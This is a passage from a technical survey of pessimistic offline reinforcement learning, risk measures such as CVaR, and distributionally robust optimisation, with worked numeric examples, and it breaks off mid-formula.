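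Spurious correlation is the optimizer's curse in a problem with many steps. Even unbiased errors along the policy's path don't average out to zero, because the same errors helped to select the policy. They would average out if the policy came from separate data.

The two-move example shows how the parts combine. Its figures assume that the two well-recorded averages are correct and that the rare action's true value is 0.3.

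| Part of the loss | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.7 | −0.012 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.012 |
| Optimisation error | −0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the system overestimates the rare action by 0.7. It believes that it is gaining 0.4 over the left-hand path, so its net loss is 0.3. With a valid penalty no estimate is too high, so spurious correlation cannot be positive. Optimisation error cannot be positive either, because the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Only intrinsic uncertainty can add to the loss, and it is at most 2Γ at each step. The loss is therefore at most

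2 × (the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet, on average, along its path)

A valid penalty also makes the estimated value of the chosen policy a lower bound on its true value. Chen and colleagues prove this for problems with a discount factor γ. Suppose some estimates exceeded the policy's true values, and let g be the largest excess. The penalty already covers the error in a single update, so any excess must come from the values of later states, where it is at most g and is multiplied by γ. Then g could be no larger than γg, which is impossible because g is positive and γ is less than 1. A hospital could compare this lower bound with the results of its current practice before adopting a policy.

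The size of the penalty depends on what the system assumes about the problem. Jin and colleagues work out the case of a linear Markov decision process, in which d known features of each state and action determine the expected reward and the next state's probabilities through weighted sums. Their penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

Here φ is the list of features for the state and action, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus the identity matrix, and β scales the penalty. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), much like the margin for a single choice.

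When actions share features, records of one action also reduce the penalty on others, so the data can support an action that was never tried. Suppose the records contain 100 trials of an action with features (1, 0) and 100 of an action with features (0, 1). Both have a penalty of about 0.10β, and so does an untried action with features (0.6, 0.8). Without the records of the second action, the untried action's penalty would be 0.80β.

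### Why the records need to cover only one good policy

The only penalties in the bound on the loss are those along the best policy's path. Earlier theory usually required data covering the path of every possible policy. In a problem with 20 successive two-way choices, each leading to a new state, the data would have to cover more than a million final states.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure the weaker requirement with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C\*. For each pair of state and action, they divide its share of the best policy's visits by its share of the records, and C\* is the largest of these ratios. If an expert who follows the best policy produced half the records, C\* is at most 2, whatever the other half contains. If the expert produced 1% of them, C\* is at most 100.

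For a single choice, the loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule is at most on the order of √(C\*/N), where N is the total number of records. N/C\* is roughly the number of records that concern the best action, so adding bad actions does little harm. Rashidinejad and colleagues also note that the proof works when the rule is compared with policies other than the best one. The rule therefore does nearly as well as any policy the records cover, even if they leave out the best policy.

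Requiring good records of the best action also changes the result of Xiao and colleagues, who found that pessimistic and neutral rules tie in the worst case. Under this requirement, the pessimistic rule keeps a small worst-case loss, unlike the rule that picks the action with the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every number of records from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for over 90% of the records and the highest-average rule still loses almost 0.3 on average. The case for pessimism therefore depends on whether the people or systems that produced the records often acted well.

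If they always acted well, a system could simply copy them. Imitation learning does this, and its loss can shrink in proportion to 1/N, whereas offline learning from mixed records usually manages 1/√N. One pessimistic algorithm can achieve both rates without knowing how good the records are. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove this for problems with at least two states and one decision in each, where the loss is at most of the order of

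√( S(C\* − 1)/N ) + S/N

and S is the number of states. The second term comes from states where the records never show the best action. The first vanishes when C\* is 1, which means that an expert produced everything. The values below are for ten states. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the loss scales and not how large it would be.

| C\* | 10,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
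|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1.1 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| 11 | 0.101 | 0.010 |

A hundred times as many records reduce the loss a hundredfold with pure expert data, but only about tenfold in the other rows.

The lower-confidence-bound rule can be far from the best when there is only one state. If the operator knew which action was best and took it two-thirds of the time, then with 200 records, choosing the most frequent action has an expected loss below 0.00001. The lower-confidence-bound rule also uses the observed payoffs, which can lead it to choose a worse action. A very large penalty makes it choose the most frequent action too, but that approach fails when the best action makes up less than half of the records. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no setting of the penalty is optimal in both situations.

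For Markov decision processes, Chen and colleagues give the number of records needed to come within ε of the best policy's value, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

N ≈ S · C\* / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

No algorithm can reduce the required number of samples, N, by more than a logarithmic factor. The number of actions does not appear in the formula for N, and N can be smaller than the number of transition probabilities in the problem, so a system can find a good policy without enough data to learn how its environment works. But longer horizons require much more data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies N by 1,000 for the same ε, or by 10 if ε grows in proportion to the values.

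Reaching this limit requires a penalty that reflects how much the next state's value varies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can be as high as 100, and a penalty based only on that range is about 1 after 10,000 records (again without constants). If the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5, a variance-based penalty is about 0.06. The result also doesn't require a model of the environment. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract penalties while learning action values directly. When ε is small, the number of records needed by a version that reduces the variance of its updates is also of the lowest possible order.

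### Penalising a whole policy

Subtracting a penalty at every state and action can be too cautious, because different states may not be able to have their worst values at the same time. Suppose a policy leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and only two value functions fit the data. In one, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 2, and in the other these values are swapped. The policy is worth 6 in both cases. If the system uses a separate lower bound for each state, it values both X and Y at 2, so it would reject the policy in favour of an alternative known to be worth 4.

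*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism once, at the starting state. For each policy, the method collects the value functions that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the recorded data, and uses the lowest starting value among them as the policy's score. It then chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, both value functions give a starting value of 6, so the method chooses the policy over the certain 4.

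Even a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation will differ from its targets (the recorded reward plus the value of the recorded next state), because the next state is partly random. Xie and colleagues therefore take the function's squared difference from these targets and subtract the smallest one that any function in the system's class could achieve. The remainder estimates how far the function is from satisfying the equation.

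The method needs no error bound for each state and action, but it assumes that the class of functions satisfies realizability and completeness. Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation to the value of every candidate policy. Completeness means that it also contains a good approximation to the result of applying a Bellman update to any of its members. Under these assumptions, the method competes with any policy whose path the records cover, and it may do so even beyond the records if the remaining value functions agree there. In linear problems with few actions, it needs about d times fewer records than the bound of Jin and colleagues requires, where d is the number of features.

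The main drawback is computation, because the exact method has to search all policies and, for each one, all consistent value functions. It also needs a tolerance for inconsistency. If the tolerance is too small, the method may discard the correct value function, and if it is too large, the method becomes overly cautious again. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that penalises value functions for their inconsistency instead of setting a tolerance, though its guarantee is somewhat weaker.

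### Why the rule prefers B to C

In the three-action example from the start, a pessimistic rule can score each action by its expected value minus k times the standard deviation across models. The odds of A and B are known, so their scores stay at 5 and 7. C scores 9 − 8.66k, which falls below 7 when k exceeds 2/8.66, or 0.231, and the rule then selects B. B yields 13 more than C on average if the fourth model is correct, and 7 less if one of the other three is.

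The pessimistic rule chooses B over A however heavily it weights the penalty. B's 5% chance of losing 50 lowers its expected value but adds nothing to its penalty, because more data would not change the odds. A rule that penalised the entire spread of payoffs would choose A for any weight above 0.462, but that would be risk aversion, which the guarantees for pessimism do not cover. Those guarantees bound how much expected value a system loses by learning from limited records, so a policy can meet them and still have a 5% chance of a large loss.

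### When the error bound is wrong

Every guarantee above needs either a valid error bound or a suitable class of functions. Counting records gives a bound in small problems, where the same state and action occur many times. A robot or a patient seldom returns to exactly the same state, so a large system has to generalise with a neural network. Nobody has a general way to bound the network's error at every state and action. Xie and colleagues call such a bound "highly nontrivial to obtain" for general classes of functions.

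In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that applying the penalty for linear problems to features learned by a neural network breaks the assumptions behind the bound and can produce misleading confidence. He adds that completeness, which Xie and colleagues need, can rarely be checked in practice, and that researchers understand offline learning poorly when the class of functions is wrong. He suggests testing on held-out data whether errors in the Bellman equation grow with the horizon. But held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so a good result is weak evidence about actions that the source never took.

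A penalty that covers the error for most actions may not be enough. Suppose it is too small for ten of 10,000 actions. The search for the highest score then tends to select one of those ten, since only they can still have inflated values. An enormous penalty would satisfy the formal condition, but every action would then score zero and the bound on the loss would be useless. A useful penalty has to cover the error for every action while staying small along at least one good path.

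Even a penalty based on the number of records can fail if the worst possible payoff is unknown. The gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.999 and loses 2,990 otherwise has a 90% chance of showing no loss in 100 trials. If no loss appears, every recorded payoff is 10, so a penalty based only on variation in the payoffs would be zero. Hoeffding's margin for payoffs with a range of 3,000 is 367, but it can be calculated only if a loss of 2,990 is known to be possible.

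The records can also mislead in a way that collecting more of them does not correct. Jin and colleagues assume that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and next state follow the environment's true probabilities. This assumption fails if, for example, doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how the patients looked. The drug would then seem better than it is. As more records arrived, the drug's penalty would shrink towards zero, but the error would remain.

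Practical systems usually replace the bound with a rougher signal, such as disagreement among several networks. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, learns rewards from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. Its theoretical analysis uses confidence sets and the lowest values consistent with them, but the tested algorithm reduces the discount factor where an ensemble's value estimates differ most. Such a signal may well discourage the worst overestimates, but a designer has to tune its strength, and the evidence for it comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

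## The case for optimising the worst outcomes

A pessimistic rule ranks B above A no matter how large a penalty it applies, even though B loses 50 one time in twenty. Advocates of risk-sensitive rules object to this ranking because they think it is wrong to maximise even a perfectly estimated average when the result falls on a single person, firm or deployment.

### Why a single result can matter more than the average

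In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. The patient will have the operation only once or twice, so they care more about how a single operation might turn out than about the average over hundreds.

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game as a test, and the game shows how far the two aims can diverge. A player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning the stake and a 20% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average final total, 268 tokens. But the player ends with nothing if any of the six bets loses, which happens 74% of the time.

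Defenders of expected utility can reply with a curved utility function. If the function is logarithmic, the best stake is 60% of the tokens each time, and the player never loses everything. Critics of expected utility therefore have to show that even a well-chosen utility function leaves something out.

### Buchak's risk function

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Expected utility theory describes a person by their utilities and probabilities. Buchak adds a third element, how much weight the person gives to the better and worse parts of a gamble. Two people may agree on how good and how likely every outcome is, and still disagree about whether a chance of something better makes up for a worse minimum. In Buchak's view, both can be rational.

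The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets her formula beside the standard one. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u(1) to u(n), and let p(j) be the probability of outcome j or better. Then

expected utility = u(1) + Σ p(j) · [u(j) − u(j−1)]

risk-weighted expected utility = u(1) + Σ r(p(j)) · [u(j) − u(j−1)]

where both sums run from j = 2 to n. Each formula starts from the guaranteed minimum and adds every possible improvement, with a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. The risk function r rises continuously from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rules agree. If r(p) is below p, uncertain improvements count for less, and the person is averse to risk.

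With r(p) = p² and payoffs as utilities, B is worth −50 + 0.95² × 60 = 4.15, so A is better. If one try has probability p of reaching a given payoff, two independent tries both reach it with probability p², so the rule values a gamble at the average payoff from the worse of two tries.

Buchak's rule also permits a common pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Maximising expected utility can't lead to both, whatever the utility function for money, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed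 from each option.

Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, slightly less than the certain million, which is worth 1. In the second choice, the options are worth 0.11² = 0.012 and 2 × 0.10² = 0.020, so the person picks the chance of $5 million. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, finds further support in Rabin's theorem about small bets, which he takes as strong evidence that a curved utility function cannot fully explain plausible aversion to risk.

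The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) replies to Buchak that expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that her theory can.

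A common way to do this is to describe the outcomes more finely. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably worse off than someone who only ever had an 11% chance. In the example above, the certain million becomes the better choice once disappointment lowers the utility of getting nothing by more than 9 units. But utilities then depend on the whole gamble as well as on what the person receives, so the theory rules out much less. The dispute also makes little practical difference to someone designing a machine, who still has to choose either a risk function or utilities that have the same effect.

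A harder problem for Buchak's rule is deciding which choices to evaluate together. With r(p) = p², an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 is worth −37.5, so someone following the rule would decline it. A thousand such bets, taken as a package, earn 25,000 on average and are worth about 22,800 under the same rule. Armendt also discusses whether one risk function can apply to all of a person's choices. Whether to evaluate choices together may well depend on who bears the results. An operator with thousands of identical robots can treat a small gamble by each robot as part of a package, but a patient facing one operation cannot.

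### Four risk measures

Engineers usually work with a risk measure, a function that turns a distribution of payoffs into one number. Four are common, and in each, X is the payoff and E is the average.

- A variance penalty scores a gamble as E[X] − λ · Var[X], where a larger λ means more aversion to spread.
- Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest payoff x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least α.
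- Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes.
- Entropic risk is −(1/θ) · ln E[exp(−θX)], where a larger θ means more aversion to risk.

Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility, with θ = 1/R, so it also belongs to expected utility theory. The measures give very different values for B.

| Measure | Setting | Value of B |
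|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | λ = 0.05 | −1.55 |
| VaR | α = 10% | 10 |
| CVaR | α = 10% | −20 |
| Entropic risk | θ = 0.05 | −3.4 |

B's VaR at 10% is 10, its best payoff, because the chance of losing is only 5%. It would still be 10 if the loss were 50,000. For this reason, Luo and Delage (2026) warn in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that optimising a single VaR may not penalise catastrophic outcomes enough.

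Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for a sound risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), and called a measure that satisfies them all coherent. They wrote the axioms for risks, where lower is better. For a value V, where higher is better, the axioms become:

- monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y whatever happens, then V(X) ≥ V(Y);
- translation invariance: adding a certain amount c to every payoff adds c to the value;
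- positive homogeneity: multiplying every payoff by a positive number k multiplies the value by k;
- superadditivity: V(X + Y) ≥ V(X) + V(Y), so combining two gambles never makes them worse than the sum of their separate values. For risks, the inequality reverses and the axiom is called subadditivity.

VaR violates the last axiom, superadditivity. At the 10% level, taking B once has a VaR of 10. Taking it twice, with independent results, has a VaR of 20, because the chance of at least one loss is only 9.75%. Taking it three times raises that chance to 14.3%, and the VaR drops to −30, the total from two wins and a loss. Superadditivity requires the VaR of three gambles to be at least the VaR of two plus the VaR of one, which is 20 + 10 = 30. If three departments of a bank each took one such gamble, every department could pass a VaR check while the bank as a whole failed it. CVaR satisfies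 the axiom here, since the three gambles together have a CVaR of −34.4, which is above the −60 obtained by adding their separate CVaRs of −20.

A variance penalty breaks monotonicity because it also penalises outcomes above the mean. An action that pays 5 or 105 with equal probability is never worse than A, but at λ = 0.05 it scores 55 − 125 = −70. Entropic risk breaks positive homogeneity. Doubling the stakes of B multiplies its value by about twelve, from −3.4 to −41. This may be reasonable for someone a large loss would ruin, so breaking that axiom is not obviously a fault. CVaR satisfies all four axioms.

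### Calculating CVaR

R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 how to find CVaR without first finding the worst outcomes:

CVaR(X) = max over y of [ y − (1/α) · E[(y − X)⁺] ]

Here (y − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the payoff below a target y, or zero if the payoff reaches the target. For B at the 10% level, a target of 0 has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, which gives 0 − 2.5/0.1 = −25. A target of 10 has an average shortfall of 0.05 × 60 = 3, which gives 10 − 3/0.1 = −20. A target of 20 gives −110, because even a win falls short of it. The maximum is −20, which is the CVaR of B. Averaging the worst 10% of outcomes directly also gives −20, since half of them are −50 and half are 10.

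Raising the target y increases the formula's value while the chance of a payoff below y is less than α, and decreases it once that chance exceeds α, so the best target is the VaR. The formula suits learning algorithms because, once y is fixed, the rest is an ordinary average that standard methods can maximise.

The choice between A and B depends on the level α. For any α of at least 5%, the CVaR of B is 10 − 3/α, so the rule selects A over B whenever α is below 60%. The same formula applies, for any α of at least 0.1%, to the earlier gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.999 and loses 2,990 otherwise. At α = 10%, both gambles therefore have a CVaR of −20, although the possible loss in one is about sixty times as large. CVaR averages the outcomes within the worst 10%, and that average can hide a rare disaster. At α = 1%, the CVaR is −50 for B and −290 for the other gamble.

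In Buchak's terms, CVaR has a risk function r(p) that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Her theory excludes this function because it requires r to rise throughout. Because of the flat part, an improvement confined to the best 90% of outcomes does not raise CVaR at 10%, which is a practical problem when a system has to learn a policy.

### Learning from the worst episodes

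The usual method, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues published in 2015, is a policy gradient. The system runs its current policy for N episodes, adds up the discounted rewards in each to get its return, and keeps only the αN episodes with the lowest returns. It then adjusts the policy in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ (R − q) · Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

The first sum runs over the episodes kept and the second over the steps in each. R is an episode's return, q is the highest return among the kept episodes, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the policy's settings that would make action a more likely in state s. Since R − q is zero or negative, the update makes the actions in these episodes less likely, most strongly in the episodes with the lowest returns.

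A second family of algorithms, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state and action, whereas the Bellman equation gives only the average. A network can represent this distribution as probabilities on a grid of payoffs or as a list of quantiles, and the system can then calculate CVaR directly. However, choosing the action with the highest CVaR at every step may not maximise the CVaR of the total return, because CVaR can be inconsistent over time. In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested two distributional methods on a simulated lunar lander, and neither learned a reasonable policy.

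Keramati and colleagues use return distributions to decide what to try next. A system that can experiment has reason to be optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, even when its aim is to avoid bad outcomes. Their method lowers the estimated chance of a return at or below each level by c/√n, where n is the number of times the system has tried the action. This moves probability from the worst returns to the best possible one. Suppose 5% of trials of B have ended in a loss, and c is 0.5. After 100 trials, the shift is 0.05, which removes the loss from the estimate and raises B's CVaR at 10% from −20 to 10. After 10,000 trials, the shift is 0.005 and the CVaR is −17, close to the original −20.

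Keramati and colleagues tested this on a diabetes simulator, where the system chose insulin doses after meals. They tuned the method on one virtual patient and tested it on three others, comparing it with a version that explored by sometimes acting at random. During learning, the share of episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third. The gain came from finding a good policy sooner. The method doesn't avoid dangerous actions while it learns, and Keramati and colleagues recommend it for settings where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

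### Wasted data and blindness to success

When α is 5%, the tail policy gradient discards 95% of its episodes, so it needs about twenty times as many as a method that uses them all. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies a worse problem, called blindness to success. The discarded episodes include the ones that went well, so the system may never learn from a better strategy it has already found.

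One example is a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. On one run in five, a guard on the short route takes a random number of points, 32 on average. The short route has the better average return, but the long one has the better CVaR at 5%, the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. During training with the tail policy gradient, which uses only those worst episodes, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%. Most of the time, in all of the worst episodes the agent met no guard and didn't reach the target, so its return was exactly −32. The return R then equals the 5% cutoff q in every episode used, so the update is zero and learning stops.

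Larger batches do not help. If a fraction β of returns share the same lowest value, and β is larger than α, Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With 400 episodes per batch, α at 5% and β at 25%, the chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make it smaller still, because their worst 5% almost never includes a better episode.

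Greenberg and colleagues' remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. It starts with α at 100%, so that the system learns from every episode, and lowers it gradually to the target. It also generates difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur, such as a guard who is present more often or charges more, and reweights the results to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned to take the long route only when both parts were used. Without the gradual schedule, it overlooked the long route, and without the difficult conditions, it settled on the short one.

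In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it, with α at 1%. CeSoR had a 28% lower CVaR cost than the alternatives. The tail policy gradient had a worse CVaR than a policy trained only to maximise the average, even though it was trained to improve the worst outcomes. In a third task, allocating servers to handle requests, the tail policy gradient kept eight servers running at all times. CeSoR normally used five and added more when demand rose. It had a better CVaR than the tail policy gradient and lost less average performance.

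CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions. A simulator often provides this, but a system learning from real traffic may have to train on whatever conditions occur.

### Using every episode

Three later methods remove that requirement. Luo and colleagues mix two policies in each state, a risk-neutral one that learns from all the stored episodes and an adjustable one trained with the tail policy gradient. A learned weight sets how often the agent uses each. This suits tasks where caution matters only in some places, such as the start of a maze where one turn leads past a guard. In tests on two simulated walking robots, with α at 20%, the robots trained with the tail policy gradient alone stayed near the starting point, while those trained with the mixture learned to walk away from a region with noisy rewards.

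Mead and colleagues keep every episode but lower any return above a cap to the cap. This method follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed cap y, the capped return min(R, y) equals y minus the shortfall below y, so maximising the average capped return minimises the average shortfall. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return finds a policy with the best CVaR.

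The choice between A and B depends on the cap. A has the better CVaR at 10%, and its VaR is 5. With a cap of 5, A scores 5 and B scores 0.95 × 5 − 2.5 = 2.25, so the method picks A. With any cap above about 7.9, B scores higher. Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm moves it towards the current policy's VaR after each update and keeps it above a minimum.

Mead and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of the guarded maze, with six training runs for each algorithm. They also adapted PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, to learn from only the worst 5% of episodes.

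| Method | Long, safe route | Short route | Target not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO on the worst 5% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tail policy gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The results depended on the minimum cap. In the mazes, a low minimum, just above the score for doing nothing, worked best, and a minimum at the theoretically correct value often led to the short route. On the lunar lander, a minimum based on the score for doing nothing did not work consistently. Mead and colleagues first had to train a risk-neutral policy for 400,000 extra steps to set a better minimum.

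Luo and Delage take a third approach, based on the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. A form of the Bellman equation exists for quantiles, so a system can learn them from every episode. Their algorithm adds this quantile signal to the tail policy gradient and can phase it out during training. In their experiments, with ten runs per method, it settled quickly on the safe route in a maze, while return capping did so in only some runs. On the lunar lander, it was the only method that almost always landed on the side without noise. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but phasing it out preserves the tail policy gradient's convergence properties.

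Each new method performs best in the paper that introduces it, but training conditions differ somewhat between papers, so the ranking is uncertain. The tests also differ in how much average reward a policy gives up by being cautious. In the lander and pendulum tasks that Luo and Delage used, the noise in the risky region averages zero, so a policy can avoid that region without losing any average reward. Mead and colleagues made their lander task harder by adding 70 points for landing on the noisy side. In that version, the mixture policy learned to land on the noisy side, while return capping still learned to land on the safe side.

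### When the prediction has no bad tail

In all these experiments, the episodes came from the same simulator that later tested the policy. A system that relies on a learned predictor can account only for the bad outcomes that the predictor includes. If the predictor averages the four models of C into a single payoff, C appears to have a payoff of 9 every time. Its CVaR is 9 at every level, compared with 5 for A and −20 for B at 10%. The rule rejects B, whose odds are known, and picks C, whose payoff is −6 if the fourth model is correct.

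Sampling a model at random for each episode would fix this case. C would return −6 in one episode in four, so its CVaR at 10% would be −6 and the rule would pick A. But the choice would then depend on the probability given to each model. If the fourth model had a probability of only 1%, C would have a CVaR of 12, and the rule would pick C again.

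## The case for optimising against the worst plausible model

CVaR rejects C only if the fourth model's probability is high enough, and that probability is often unknown. A third group of rules does not use this probability. The decision-maker lists the plausible models, scores each action by its lowest expected value under any of them, and takes the action with the highest score. C scores −6 whether the fourth model's probability is 25% or 1%.

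### Wald's rule and Ellsberg's urns

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied choices in which nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. His rule, now known as maximin, picks the action with the best worst case. The choice depends on what counts as a case. If the cases are single outcomes, the worst are 5 for A, −50 for B and −6 for C, so the rule picks A. If the cases are models, the worst expected payoffs are 5 for A, 7 for B and −6 for C, so the rule picks B.

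Engineers use robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, to guard against the worst values that uncertain quantities can take. They use distributionally robust optimisation to guard against the worst probability distribution for those quantities. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that researchers turned to distributions because the older method treats all the values it allows for alike and can be too conservative.

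The usual argument for taking unknown odds seriously is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones. Another holds 100 red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this preference. It would require red and blue each to have less than an even chance in that urn, but the two chances must add up to 1.

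Maximin over models explains both preferences. If the player treats every share of red from 30% to 70% as plausible, a bet on either colour from the second urn is worth 30 in the worst case, compared with 50 for the first urn.

Kuhn and colleagues cite many studies that find this aversion to unknown odds in financial markets, insurance and even rhesus macaques. These studies show that the aversion is common, but a defender of expected utility can call it a common mistake, so showing that it is reasonable requires a separate argument.

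### Which axiom Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened

Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same consequences whenever some event occurs, those consequences should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg also described an urn that tests this principle, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If a winning bet pays 90, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to both, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Maximin ranks each bet by its lowest expected payoff across all possible numbers of black balls, from 0 to 60. This is 30 for red, 0 for black, 60 for "black or yellow" and 30 for "red or yellow", so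 maximin gives the popular choices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem concerns actions whose results may themselves be gambles with known odds. In that setting, the independence axiom does the work of the sure-thing principle. They replaced it with two weaker conditions:

- certainty independence: mixing two actions with the same fixed payoff, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking;
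- uncertainty aversion: if two actions are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

The urn with unknown shares of red and blue shows why full independence must be dropped. Bets on red and on blue are each worth 30. If the player tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to name, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture is worth 50. Full independence would require it to be worth 30. The mixture is worth more because the bets hedge each other, each doing well where the other does badly. A fixed payoff cannot hedge anything, so independence can still hold for mixtures with fixed payoffs.

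Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions, together with some less disputed ones, acts as if they rank actions by their lowest expected utility over a set of distributions, a rule called maxmin expected utility. But the set summarises the person's own preferences, so an engineer can't use the theorem to find out which models to guard against.

### A penalty instead of a boundary

A hard set treats a model just inside its boundary as fully credible and ignores one just outside. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who adapted robust control to economics, use a soft penalty instead. They start from a reference distribution P and score an action with payoff X by

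min over Q of [ E_Q[X] + θ · KL(Q, P) ]

Here E_Q is the average under the distribution Q, and KL(Q, P) = Σ q · ln(q/p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when Q equals P and grows as they become more different. One can imagine an opponent who can choose any Q but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of divergence. A smaller θ makes the rule more cautious.

Suppose P gives C's fourth model a probability of 25%, and θ is 20. The opponent raises the 25% to 47.5%, which lowers C's expected payoff from 9 to 4.5. The penalty is θ times the divergence of 0.118, which adds back 2.4, so C scores 6.85. If the opponent may change only the probabilities of the models, B still scores 7, and the rule narrowly picks B.

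The minimum has a closed form, −θ · ln E_P[exp(−X/θ)], which is the certainty equivalent for exponential utility. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) describes the same equivalence for Markov decision processes. This equivalence means the choice can depend on which probabilities the opponent may change. If those probabilities include the odds within each model, B's score falls to −3.4 and the rule selects C, even though everyone knows B's odds.

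### Intervals and moment conditions

The set of distributions in a hard rule is called its ambiguity set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) treats three families as standard: moment conditions, divergence balls and Wasserstein balls. Intervals are simpler than all three and make a good starting point.

An interval set gives each outcome's probability a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst distribution, one gives every outcome its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. Suppose B's odds were unknown and 100 trials had produced 95 wins of 10 and 5 losses of 50. An exact 95% upper limit for the chance of a loss is 10.2%, so B's worst-case expected payoff is 10 − 60 × 0.102, or 3.9.

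Intervals allow for errors in the probabilities of listed outcomes but not for outcomes missing from the list. They can also lead to very cautious decisions when there are many outcomes, since the probabilities of several bad ones may reach their upper limits together. For continuous quantities, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Confidence Bands for Probability Density Functions* (2019) uses a band around the whole density curve.

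A moment set contains every distribution with certain averages, usually a given mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used one in 1958 to work out how much stock a shop should order before it knows the demand. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the shop orders 100 units. In this moment set, expected sales are lowest, at 90 units, when demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If demand had a normal distribution, they would be 92.

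Nobody has to search through all the distributions to prove this. If demand is z, the shop sells z or 100, whichever is smaller, and the curve

100 − (120 − z)²/80

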